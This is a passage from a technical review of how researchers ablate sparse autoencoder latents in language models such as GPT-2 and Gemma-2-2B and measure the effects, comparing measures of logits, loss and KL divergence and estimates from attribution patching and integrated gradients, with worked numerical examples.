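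A sparse latent seems different because it is zero on almost every token, so the later layers usually work without its contribution. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* adds that removing a latent's whole contribution is practical because it leaves no ablation strength to tune.

Suppose a latent fires on a fraction p of tokens, always equally strongly, and raises some later quantity by c when it does. Zeroing the latent gives a mean squared error of pc² in that quantity. The best constant replacement raises the quantity by the average amount, pc, on every token, which leaves an error of p(1 − p)c². Zeroing therefore gives 1/(1 − p) times the error of the best constant. This ratio is 1.02 for a latent that fires on 2% of tokens, 2 for one that fires on 50%, and 10 for one that fires on 90%. Replacing the activation with its value on a randomly chosen token gives twice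 the error of the best constant at any firing rate.

On this measure, zero is close to ideal for a rare latent and better than resampling for any latent that fires on fewer than half the tokens. But p has to be the firing rate on the text under study, because a Python latent may be rare in general and still fire on almost every token in a set of Python prompts.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, so the two latents together represent positions along a single line. Position along some of these lines tracks how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Every token has such a distance, so the quantity is never absent. When one latent in the pair is zero, the other is often active.

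When one latent represents the positive values along a line and its partner represents the negative ones, zeroing the first latent changes every positive value to 0 and leaves the negative values unchanged. This removes only part of the signal, and the 0 may itself be meaningful, for example by representing the middle of a sentence. To remove the information along a latent's direction, Sun and colleagues instead set the residual stream's component in that direction to the value given by the decoder's offset b. In Gemma-2-2B, doing this for some dense latents changed the spread of the next-token probabilities much more than doing it for randomly chosen latents, so these dense latents are not just noise from training the autoencoder.

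Zeroing even a rare latent can supply false evidence to the later layers, as well as removing information. The Arabic-script latent is normally at zero when the text is in some other script, so zeroing it in the middle of an Arabic sentence supplies evidence against Arabic, which conflicts with the rest of the vector. This is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, even though zero is the latent's most common value. The squared-error calculation may understate the harm, because cross-entropy loss rises steeply when a model becomes confident in a wrong answer.

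A zero activation also doesn't guarantee that the concept is absent. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-2B that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". On that word, a more specific latent has a much larger ablation effect than any other. They call this absorption, meaning that the specific latent has taken over the function of the general one. Setting the general latent to zero on other words beginning with S therefore gives it a value that it already takes on some such words.

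*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) describes an attempt to remove hazardous biological knowledge from an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B by changing the activations of selected latents. Setting them to zero was ineffective, but setting them to negative values, which a ReLU latent can never produce, worked. Zeroing may have failed for several reasons, such as other latents or the error term carrying the same knowledge. A negative value removes the latent's contribution and also pushes the activation vector in the opposite direction, so its success is weaker evidence that the model was using that latent than success with zero would have been.

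## Measuring the effect on logits and loss, and how effects are distributed

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so removing one latent from a 64-token text can change about three million logits. Researchers summarize these changes as one number per latent, using different measures, and a latent that ranks high on one measure can rank low on another.

### Six measures of one ablation

Suppose a model has only three possible next tokens after "The teacher": "is", "are" and "was", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Removing a latent for the present tense lowers the first two logits by 0.5 each and raises the third by 1. The probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31.

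| Measure | Ablation effect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "is" | −0.5 | Changes in the other logits |
| Logit of "is" minus logit of "are" | 0 | Anything that moves both answers equally |
| Log-probability of "is" | −0.27 | Which tokens gained the lost probability |
| KL divergence | 0.14 | Whether the prediction got better or worse |
| Cross-entropy loss, if "was" comes next | −1.23 | Changes that don't alter the probability of "was" |
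| Accuracy, if "is" is correct | 0 | Anything that leaves the top token in place |

A change in a single logit means little on its own. If the ablation had also added 3 to all three logits, the logit of "is" would have risen by 2.5 instead of falling by 0.5, but the probabilities would have been the same. Researchers therefore have to remove any shift common to all the logits or choose a measure that it doesn't affect. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) use single logits to study latents that respond to one word. They ablate each latent wherever it fires and record the change in that word's logit. They compare the results with those for other latents of similar strength, but this corrects for a common shift only if the other latents produce a similar one.

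The difference between two logits does not change when both shift by the same amount. It works for questions such as whether the model gets the verb's number right, but in the example, ablation leaves it unchanged even though the latent more than triples the probability of "was".

Log-probability and KL divergence take every logit into account. If δ_k is the change in the logit of token k, and p_k is that token's original probability, then

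change in log-probability of token i = δ_i − ln Σ_k p_k exp(δ_k),

KL divergence = ln Σ_k p_k exp(δ_k) − Σ_k p_k δ_k.

Adding the same constant to every δ_k changes neither result. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the δ_k, weighted by the original probabilities, so it grows with the square of the change. If ablating one latent changes the logits ten times as much as ablating another, the KL divergence is about 100 times as large.

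The change in cross-entropy loss measures how much a latent helps the model on real text, but a single value depends heavily on which token comes next. Here the loss rises by 0.27 nats if the next token is "is" and falls by 1.23 if it is "was". The KL divergence is the average of these changes over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's original probabilities, and is never negative.

Accuracy is the coarsest of the six measures. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) ablated single latents in Gemma-2-2B and found that the model's top token changed in only 1.7–11.0% of cases, depending on the dictionary. Accuracy is more useful when several latents are removed together. Hoang and colleagues removed nine at once, which cut accuracy on a task of matching trigger words to labels from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine similarly active latents chosen at random left accuracy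 at 93.6% on average.

The choice of measure can affect a study's conclusions even when the runs are identical. Noël tested whether latents have larger effects when their decoder directions feed more directly into the logits. Across 1,500 latents, the correlation was 0.30 when effects were measured by KL divergence, 0.23 by the absolute change in the top token's probability, and 0.10 by whether the top token changed. The last correlation may be lower partly because the top token rarely changes, which weakens any correlation with such changes.

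### Effects on later latents

Researchers can also measure how ablating a latent affects latents in the next layer. This helps show which later computations depend on the ablated latent, and it can detect effects that never reach the output.

Balcells and colleagues did this for all 11 pairs of adjacent layers in GPT-2 small. Each pair of layers has about 600 million pairs of latents, far too many to test by ablation, so they first measured how closely the latents' activations matched over 10 million tokens. For example, the activations of latents for panic or fear in six successive layers had correlations of at least 0.96 from one layer to the next. They then sorted the latent pairs into ten bands by similarity and, for every pair of layers, tested ten latent pairs from each band by ablating the earlier latent.

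The average change in the later latent grew with similarity on all four similarity measures, but the relationship was weak. Two latents can fire together because one helps cause the other or because something else causes both, and only the ablation can distinguish these cases.

Even then, a small change does not rule out a causal link, because another latent in the earlier layer may be enough to keep the later one active. Balcells and colleagues also averaged the signed changes before taking the absolute value, so the result can be close to zero if an earlier latent raises a later one on some tokens and lowers it on others. Raw changes are also hard to compare across later latents because their maximum activations vary widely, so a change of 1 could be trivial for one latent and switch another off.

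### What averaging hides

The same cancellation affects measures of the output. In 46% of Noël's measurements, ablation raised the probability of the token the model had originally ranked first. If a latent raises that probability by 0.1 in half of its contexts and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes the probability in every context.

Averaging the whole list of logit changes doesn't avoid this problem. A latent that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt should raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Even latents for fixed facts rarely push the logits in one consistent direction. Of the 10,632 latents that Hoang and colleagues selected for their role in representing the countries of cities, only 25 did.

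If a researcher averages absolute effects instead, a latent that helps the model and one that harms it can get the same score. Small numerical errors also add up instead of averaging out. Reporting both averages helps because a large absolute average with a signed average near zero suggests that the latent's role depends on context.

Averaging over all tokens can hide the effects of a latent that rarely fires, even when those effects all have the same sign. Suppose one latent fires on 1 token in 10,000, and ablating it raises the loss by 1 nat on those tokens. Its average effect over all tokens is 0.0001 nats. Another latent fires on half of all tokens, and ablating it raises the loss by 0.001 nats each time, for an average of 0.0005 nats. The second latent's average effect is five times as large, although the first has 1,000 times the effect on the tokens where it fires.

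The second latent does matter more for the total loss over a large body of text. To learn what the first latent does, one should average only over the tokens where it fires and report its firing rate separately. This requires a lot of text. In Noël's smallest collection, of about 49,000 tokens, a latent that fires on 1 in 10,000 tokens would fire about five times. Cho and colleagues use about 524,000 tokens and discard any latent that fires at fewer than five positions, which excludes most latents that fire less than once in 100,000 tokens.

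Averaging over those tokens can still miss effects on later ones. Noël compared the KL divergence three tokens after the ablated position with the divergence at the position itself. The later divergence was 38% as large for latents at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and 36% at layer 12, but only 8% at layer 19 and 2% at layer 24. Conversely, looking for latents only at the position where the model gives its answer would miss many of those that had noticeable effects in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

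Many studies save time by measuring each latent only at the token where it fires most strongly. Noël tested how much the choice of token matters by training six autoencoders from the same starting weights, so that each latent had a counterpart in the other five. For 200 latents, measured at six positions in each autoencoder, differences between positions accounted for 67% of the variance in effects, compared with 17% for differences between latents.

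The token with the strongest activation also depends on the autoencoder. Noël matched latents between pairs of autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma models. Depending on the pair, only 30–48% of the matched latents fired most strongly on the same token. Two papers that follow the usual practice may therefore measure essentially the same latent on different text and report different effects.

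### How concentrated one latent's effect is

Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether removing a latent changes a few predictions or disturbs the whole vocabulary. They reasoned that if a model's computations are sparse, its natural features should have sparse effects too. They took autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and ablated the latents at a given token one by one. For each latent, they did the following:

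1. Record the change in every logit at 16 positions, none earlier than the ablated one.
2. At each position, subtract the median change to remove any common shift.
3. Join the results into one vector v. With GPT-2's vocabulary, v has n = 50,257 × 16 = 804,112 entries.
4. Compute (L1/L2)² / n, where L1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares.

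Before the division by n, the ratio can be read as the effective number of entries that the ablation changes. It is 1 if a single entry changes and n if all entries change by the same amount. The final score therefore ranges from 1/n to 1, and a lower score means a more concentrated effect.

Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens and the logit changes at a single position are (5, 3, 1, 1, 1). The median change is 1, and subtracting it leaves (4, 2, 0, 0, 0). The absolute values sum to 6 and the squares sum to 20, so there are 6²/20 = 1.8 effective entries and the score is 1.8/5 = 0.36. Without the subtraction, the score would be 0.65.

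Subtracting the median works better here than subtracting the mean. If the changes are (5, 0, 0, 0, 0), the median is zero, so subtracting it leaves them unchanged and the score is 0.2, the lowest possible with five entries. Subtracting the mean would give (4, −1, −1, −1, −1) and a score of 0.64, as though the ablation had affected most of the vocabulary.

Latents scored 10–14%, while ablating single coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels, gave about 60%, only slightly better than the 2/π (64%) expected for random vectors. Latents therefore have much more selective effects than coordinates. Their effects are still broad, because 10–14% of n is 80,000 to 113,000 entries, equivalent to 5,000–7,000 tokens at each of the 16 positions.

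The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect. Doubling every entry of v leaves it unchanged, so a latent with a negligible effect can score as well as an important one. Because v spans 16 positions, a low score can come from a brief effect rather than a selective one. An effect confined to one position can't score above 1/16, or 6.25%, even if it changes every logit there.

Latents had sparser effects in autoencoders that allow more latents to be active at once, perhaps because each latent can then carry a narrower part of the vector. This trend reversed at k = 512 active latents, which approaches the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream. There, many latents fire on a large share of tokens, and Gao and colleagues consider their effects less interpretable. Increasing the total number of latents generally made effects sparser.

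### How effects vary between latents

Effects are also concentrated in a few latents. Noël sampled 300 latents from each of nine Gemma Scope dictionaries, which covered two depths and three widths. The largest effect in each sample was 33 to 464 times the median. The top 5% (15 latents) accounted for 36% to 73% of the total effect.

KL divergence makes such gaps look wider because, for small changes in the logits, it grows with the square of the change. A latent with 464 times the KL divergence of another may move the logits only about 22 times as far. A few latents can also dominate the statistics. In one of Noël's comparisons, dropping the largest of 240 latents reduced a ratio of variances from 42 to 7 but left the ratio of medians unchanged. The most influential latent Noël found promotes the letter "k" and had 12 times the effect of the next most influential.

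Some latents may also rank near the top partly because of how the autoencoder divides up the residual stream. Delisle and Tan found that the roughly 1% of latents that together reconstruct the stream's dominant direction had 2–66 times their proportional share of the total effect.

Many latents barely affect even the word they stand for. Cho and colleagues compared types of word across 26,594 single-word latents in six models. Only 13% of the latents for ordinary nouns changed their own word's logit by more than 0.1, which changes a token's odds by about 10%. The share was 38% for function words such as "the" and 58% for numbers. These proportions vary between models and dictionaries. In a separate check on Llama-3.1-8B, 70% of the single-word latents passed the same threshold.

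Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, scored all 16,384 latents of a dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using gradients to estimate each latent's effect instead of ablating it. They then computed (L1/L2)² over the scores, a ratio that Gao and colleagues apply to logits, and got an effective number of about 280 latents, or 1.7% of the dictionary. This agrees with Noël's finding that a few latents account for much of the total effect. However, the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the effects of zero ablation.

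**Layer.** Whether effects grow or shrink with depth depends on the measure. Cho and colleagues found that removing a single-word latent lowered its word's logit more in late layers than in early ones. The table gives the average changes for two models, each with Gemma Scope and BatchTopK autoencoders. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token.

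| Model and autoencoders | First quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 4 |

A small change from ablating an early-layer latent doesn't necessarily mean that the latent is unimportant. An early latent that detects the word "dog" has no obvious reason to make the model predict "dog" again, so its main effects may be on other words. Cho and colleagues also converted the residual stream at later layers directly into logits to measure how much an ablation disturbed the layers after it. The total disturbance was 4–16 times as large for early ablations as for late ones. Some of this difference may reflect the number of layers left to disturb, which is about 22 for a latent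 in the first quarter of Gemma-2-2B and about three for one in the last quarter.

Sarkar and Deka's estimates move in the opposite direction to the logit changes in the table. The score a latent needed to rank in the top 2% fell by a factor of 20 between layers 1 and 23 of Gemma-2-2B. Sarkar and Deka restricted the calculation to the last token of each text. If that means they measured only the output there, latents that fired earlier would count only as far as their effects reached that token, and Noël's results show that effects from late layers hardly spread to later tokens. A cutoff chosen at one layer is therefore a poor guide to which latents matter at another.

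Latents that fire often tend to have larger effects, partly because they make larger contributions to the residual stream. In Noël's data, the median length of the subtracted vector was 14.8 for the 10% of latents that fired most often and 3.6 for the 10% that fired least often. When Noël divided each effect by this length, firing rate no longer predicted the result.

Dividing the effect by the length of the edit can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared the rarest tenth of latents in a trained dictionary with latents of similar frequency in a random one. The trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones before the division and 1.69 times after it. The effect before division measures how much a latent contributes, while the effect after division is meant to measure how sensitive the model is to the latent's direction. But for small edits, KL divergence grows roughly with the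 square of the edit's length, so dividing by the length once doesn't fully remove the influence of size.

Sarkar and Deka found no consistent relationship between latents' scores and their firing rates across 20 autoencoders of four types. In three types, latents that fired rarely were more likely to have high scores, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.70. In the fourth type, TopK autoencoders, the correlation was +0.74.

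**Dictionary width.** A wider dictionary can contain more latents with large estimated effects, but they make up a smaller share of the total. In Sarkar and Deka's smallest dictionary, 328 of the 16,384 latents (2%) had estimated effects above a set threshold. In a dictionary 64 times as wide, with a similar number of latents active on each token, 1,427 (0.14%) did. But a dictionary four times as wide as the smallest had only 171, so the count did not rise steadily with width.

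These figures depend on the threshold and on whether the number of active latents is matched between dictionaries. When Sarkar and Deka let that number vary, the count rose from 328 to 28,801. When they matched it and used a threshold one-tenth as high, the count rose by a factor of 21 instead of 4.35. Their two checks on the threshold are also inconsistent. One gives a factor of 12 at 0.3 times the original threshold, and the other gives a factor of less than 5 at 0.25 times.

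No published study appears to give the exact ablation effect of every latent in a large dictionary on ordinary text. Noël measured exact effects for samples of a few hundred latents per dictionary, Cho and colleagues measured them only for single-word latents, and Sarkar and Deka covered every latent but only estimated the effects. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. If 64 latents are active on each token, removing each one separately at every position of a 512-token text takes 32,768 runs of the model.

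## Estimating ablation effects from gradients

Most studies need many texts, so measuring every latent's effect with a separate run soon takes too much compute. For each text, researchers can instead estimate all the effects from one ordinary run and one backward pass, which calculates how the output would respond to a tiny change in each internal value. This method, called attribution patching, works well when the output changes in proportion to the size of the edit, but it can fail badly otherwise.

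### The first-order estimate

Let m(r) be the output measure when latent j has activation r and everything else in the setup is the same. In the original run, r equals z_j. A first-order Taylor expansion around that point gives

m(r) − m(z_j) ≈ (r − z_j) m′(z_j).

The estimate is the size of the edit times the slope of the output at the starting point. Changing the activation moves the residual stream along d_j, so the slope is d_j·g, where g is the gradient of the output measure with respect to h. For zero ablation, the estimate becomes

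−z_j (d_j·g).

One backward pass gives g at every position, and one dot product per latent then gives the slope, so a dictionary with a million latents needs no more model runs than one with a thousand. Summing a latent's estimates over positions estimates the effect of removing it everywhere, and −e·g estimates the effect of removing the error term.

Marks and colleagues get these slopes by writing the autoencoder's decomposition into the model's computation and using automatic differentiation with respect to each activation. They treat the error term as a constant. Otherwise, because the error is computed as h minus the reconstruction, raising an activation would raise the reconstruction and lower the error by the same amount, and every slope would be zero. Holding the error constant matches an ablation that keeps the error term. For an ablation without it, the gradient has to come from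 a run in which the reconstruction replaces h.

The estimate must also assume the same replacement value as the ablation. For mean ablation, the estimate is (E[z_j] − z_j)(d_j·g), which is usually not zero where the latent is inactive. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) replaced the signals on individual connections with their means in a model of the fruit fly's visual system, a very different network from a language model. Estimates that assumed the same means had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects, compared with 0.13 for estimates that assumed zeros.

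Attribution patching does not work with every output measure. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the KL divergence from the original predictions is zero before any edit and can never be negative. It is therefore at a minimum on the original run, so its gradient is zero and the method would estimate zero effect for every latent. Accuracy has the same problem because a tiny edit almost never changes the top token.

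### Averaging the slope along the path

The slope at the starting point may differ a lot from the slopes on the way to the replacement value. Integrated gradients use the average slope along the whole path:

m(r) − m(z_j) = (r − z_j) × (average of m′ between z_j and r).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this is exact. In practice, researchers approximate the average with a few points.

Suppose m(z) = sigmoid(2z − 2), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the original activation is 3. The output is sigmoid(4) = 0.982. Setting the activation to zero gives sigmoid(−2) = 0.119, so the ablation effect is −0.863. But the curve is almost flat at z = 3, with a slope of 0.0353, so attribution patching gives −3 × 0.0353 = −0.106, about an eighth of the true effect.

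For integrated gradients with three steps, we divide the path into three equal parts and take the slopes at the midpoints 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The slopes are 0.393, 0.393 and 0.090, which average 0.292. The estimate is −3 × 0.292 = −0.877, close to the true effect.

Marks and colleagues use ten evenly spaced points, starting at the replacement value and stopping one step short of the original value. Their printed formula adds up the ten slopes, but it should average them. In this example, the points would be 0, 0.3 and so on up to 2.7. The estimate would be −0.886, slightly worse than with three midpoints, because the ten points are closer on average to the replacement value than to the original.

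*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½(r − z_j)² m″(z_j). It also divides the path into steps and applies this correction again at the start of each step.

| Method | Backward passes | Effect of zeroing the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | −0.106 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 2 | −0.412 |
| Second-order correction, three steps | 6 | −0.939 |
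| Integrated gradients, three midpoints | 3 | −0.877 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points from 0 to 2.7 | 10 | −0.886 |
| The ablation itself | 0 | −0.863 |

None of these estimates is worth computing for a single latent, because ablating it takes only one extra forward run, which takes less compute than a backward pass and gives the exact effect. Gradients save compute only when the same backward pass is used to estimate the effects of many latents.

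### Moving one latent or many

Integrated gradients recover a latent's ablation effect exactly only if that latent alone changes along the path, which requires several backward passes for each latent. To save computation, researchers have to change many latents together and compute all their gradients at each point.

Those slopes can misestimate the effect of removing a single latent. Suppose m = z_1 z_2 and both activations are 1. Removing either latent changes m by −1. If both activations shrink to 0 together, the slope for latent 1 is z_2, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5. The same holds for latent 2, so each latent gets an estimate of −0.5. The two estimates correctly add up to −1, the effect of removing both latents, but neither matches the effect of removing one. Attribution patching happens to be exact here because the slope at the starting point is 1 for both latents.

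The joint path can also overestimate the size of an effect. If m = z_1 + z_2 − z_1 z_2, either latent alone keeps the output at 1, so removing one has no effect, but the joint path still assigns −0.5 to each.

Published methods differ in whether they move only the component under study. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) does. Zhang and Wang do the same for attention heads and distinguish this from EAP-IG, a common variant that moves everything at once. Marks and colleagues write their formula for a single latent or error term, but say that the calculation can run in parallel for all latents and error terms that don't affect one another, and that the amount of computation grows with the number of points and the depth of the model. If the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of latents, all the latents in a layer must be moving together. Their estimates therefore need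 not converge to single-latent effects, however many points they use.

### Where the errors come from

Zhang and Wang use the second-order term to find out what attribution patching leaves out. For zero ablation of a latent, the true effect minus the estimate is

½ z_j² d_jᵀKd_j + higher-order terms,

where K is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to h. This error grows with the square of the activation, whereas the estimate grows only in proportion to it. Doubling an activation therefore roughly doubles the relative error, and the estimates are least reliable where a latent fires strongly.

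In their experiments on heads and neurons, most of the error came from curvature in the layers after the edited component. Correcting only for the curvature of a neuron's own activation function raised the error to more than 750%. A latent has no such curvature because its contribution to the residual stream is proportional to its activation, so all of the error for a latent must come from the computation that follows.

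The output in the sigmoid example is saturated, meaning it is so close to its limit that a small change in the latent's activation hardly affects it, although a large change would. Attribution patching then underestimates the latent's effect. It can also overestimate the effect if the curve is steep at the original activation and flattens out toward the ablated value. With an original activation of 1, the same example gives an estimate of −0.5 and a true effect of −0.381.

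An attention head uses a softmax to turn its scores for different positions into weights that sum to 1. With two positions scored 2z and 2, the weight on the first is sigmoid(2z − 2), which flattens as z grows. A latent that makes a head attend almost entirely to one token can therefore have a tiny gradient, even if removing it would shift the head's attention to other tokens.

**Normalisation.** Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it, which can make the gradient estimate too small. Suppose the vector is (4, 3), which has length 5, and one latent contributes (4, 0). Dividing by the length makes the first entry 0.8, and removing the latent reduces it to 0. The slope of the rescaled entry with respect to the latent's contribution starts at 3²/5³ = 0.072, so the estimated change is −4 × 0.072 = −0.288, about a third of the true change of −0.8.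 When a latent makes up most of the vector, a small change in its activation mainly changes the vector's length, which the rescaling undoes.

Gradient estimates can have large relative errors when a latent's effects partly cancel. Suppose a latent raises the output by 1.0 through one route and lowers it by 0.9 through another, so removing it changes the output by −0.1. If the gradient gets the first route right but underestimates the second by 20%, at 0.72, the estimated change is −0.28, nearly three times the true change.

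Kramár and colleagues designed AtP*, a 2024 variant of attribution patching, to deal with failures such as cancellation and saturated attention. Another method, GIM, changes how gradients pass through the softmax and the normalisation. Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching for attention heads on 12 of 13 tasks. They note that GIM is meant to find faithful circuits rather than to estimate each component's effect.

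### Accuracy on latents

Marks and colleagues compared estimated ablation effects with exact ones for the latents and error terms of Pythia-70M. They used 30 prompts in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like". Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so the researchers used that method to find their circuits.

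Edits in early layers pass through more of the model, so curvature has more opportunity to make the gradient estimate inaccurate. In the first MLP layer, larger edits may also contribute to the error. Only about five latents are active there on an average token, compared with 69 to 160 in the later MLP layers, so each latent accounts for a larger share of the layer's output.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, also used integrated gradients, arguing that attribution patching is often inaccurate. They looked for latents that affect how a model continues an ambiguous opening such as "After the politician signed the bill". In Pythia-70M, they kept latents with estimated effects above 0.1, which gave 155 latents for one type of sentence and 65 for another. The two resulting circuits had faithfulness scores of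 0.20 and 3.48, where 1 would mean that the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Latents selected for their individual effects therefore may not reproduce the behaviour together, even if the estimates are good.

Guo and colleagues ran the most detailed test on latents. They ablated single latents and compared the measured change in the correct answer's log-probability with two predictions. One came from attribution patching with each prompt's own gradient. The other came from a probe that predicts the answer's log-probability from the residual stream's component along the latent's decoder direction at the final token.

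| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablations | 1,795 | 10,727 | 29,180 | 1,782 |
| Correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation with true effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with true effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| Mean absolute error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
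| Mean absolute error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |

The sign percentages cover only ablations with a nonzero effect, and the errors are measured in standard deviations of the log-probability within each task. Gradients reliably predicted whether an ablation would help or hurt in all four models, but they predicted the size of the effect much less well in the two Gemma models. Sarkar and Deka's gradient-based scores for Gemma-2-2B agreed even less with zero ablation, though they scored a whole dictionary instead of latents selected for particular tasks. Ranking Gemma latents by gradient can therefore help narrow down which ones to ablate, but it should not replace ablating them.

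On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the gradient estimates were close to the measured effects. Removing latent 99439 raised the log-probability of "Turkish" by 0.14 nats, and the gradient estimate was 0.16. Removing latent 102779 raised it by 0.011 nats, and the estimate was 0.009. The estimates were also right that removing the second latent would have a much smaller effect, even though it was a larger edit.

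To estimate an average effect over prompts, researchers should multiply the activation by the gradient on each prompt and then average the products. Suppose a latent has an activation of 5 on one prompt, where the gradient is 0.2, and an activation of 0 on another, where the gradient is −0.2. The estimated average effect of zeroing it is −(5 × 0.2 + 0)/2 = −0.5. Multiplying the average activation by the average gradient would give an estimate of zero, because the average gradient is zero. The two estimates differ by the covariance between activation and gradient. Guo and colleagues found that this covariance was larger than the product of the averages for 17–52% of the latent-task pairs they studied, depending on the model.

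### Why a correlation cannot give the effect

Much of the probe's failure came from latents that never fire at the final token. A more basic problem, which Guo and colleagues prove, is that no statistic based only on naturally occurring activations and outputs can, in general, determine the effect of an intervention.

Suppose again that a network stores the same number in two places, x_1 and x_2. Its output could be x_2, x_1 or 100x_1 − 99x_2, and we could not distinguish these by running the network on natural prompts, however many we used. Yet raising x_1 by 1 while holding x_2 fixed would change the output by 0, 1 or 100, respectively. Ablating a latent is this kind of edit, because it moves the residual stream along one direction without changing the things that normally vary with it. More prompts help only if they vary along the edited direction independently of the rest. A gradient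 avoids the problem because it is calculated from the model's own computation, which determines the slope in every direction.

Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so the natural variation within a group covered at most ten dimensions. For the typical latent, more than 99% of the length of a zero-ablation edit lay outside those dimensions. A larger sample would cover more dimensions, but latents that usually fire together would still be hard to separate.

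They also tested the predictions on small edits, adding or subtracting a little of a latent's decoder direction at the final token. For the latents with the steepest regression slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the actual effect per unit of edit, and it had the wrong sign for 21–50% of the latents, depending on the model. The gradient had the right sign in all 380 cases, and its typical error was about 0.1% or less.

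The choice of method also affects which latents researchers select. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten latents per task with each method and ablated them together on new prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the latents chosen by gradient had a larger average effect on the answer than those chosen by correlation. In 23 of the 28, they also had a larger average effect than those chosen by the statistical method that had ranked latent 102779 first, but this difference could be due to the choice of tasks.

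### What happens as edits grow

Guo and colleagues increased the size of the edit to see when the gradient estimate stops being accurate. When they moved the final token's vector by as much as the latent's maximum activation would, the true effect differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size for 4–24% of latents, depending on the model and how they had selected the latents. At five times that distance, the error was that large for 39–74% of latents. An ablation never removes more than the maximum activation at any one position, so each edit stays within the smaller of these two distances, but an ablation may edit many positions at once.

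As edits grew, the gradient's ranking of latents became less accurate before its predicted signs did. For small edits, the gradient identified the latent with the largest effect per unit of edit in all 28 combinations of model and task. At the maximum activation, it did so in only 16 combinations, though it still gave the right sign for at least 93% of latents. At five times the maximum, it identified the top latent in 5 combinations, where about 3 would be expected by chance.

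Removing several latents together also makes the edit larger. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the estimated effects of ablating two different sets of ten latents were increases of 0.13 and 0.23 nats in the log-probability of "Italian", but the log-probability actually fell by 0.10 and 0.05 nats, respectively. The estimate for removing latent 99439 alone on the same prompt was close to the true effect. The first-order estimate for a set of latents is the sum of their individual estimates, so it can't capture any interaction between them.

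### Evidence from edges, heads and neurons

Researchers have tested attribution patching more often on other parts of models, such as heads and layers, than on latents. The results may not carry over to latents, partly because removing a whole head or layer is usually a much larger edit than removing one latent.

Syed and colleagues studied edges, which are connections from one component's output to another's input. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and from this they suggest that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are. But the slope mostly reflects scatter, because an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and two equally spread sets of numbers with that correlation would have a slope of 0.52 anyway. They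 also show that the method overestimated several outlying edges, because the effect levelled off as the edit grew.

Even so, attribution patching recovered known circuits better than ACDC, a method based on real interventions, on two of the three tasks tested. Finding roughly the right components evidently doesn't require accurate effect sizes. Likewise, a method can do well on MIB, a 2025 benchmark that assesses whole circuits, without estimating individual effects accurately.

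McCann found a more serious failure in a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets. McCann replaced each of its ten heads and MLP layers with its mean and measured the change in loss. Across five trained versions of the model, the correlation between estimated and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 and was negative in three. Estimates from integrated gradients with 32 points had a correlation above 0.9995 with the measured effects in every version. As McCann acknowledges, this only checks the arithmetic, because integrated gradients for a single component must equal its ablation effect apart from the error of using finitely many points.

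McCann also tested Pythia-70M, but only on six whole layers and eight short texts. The correlation was 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients. McCann attributes the low correlation to gradients becoming small and noisy once training has brought the loss close to a minimum. But training mainly flattens the average loss over the data with respect to the weights, and the loss on a particular input can still respond strongly to an activation. Saturation may better explain the result for the bracket model, which McCann trained towards 99.99% accuracy, because the loss has almost no slope when a model is nearly certain of the right answer. A difference in logits would not saturate in this way.

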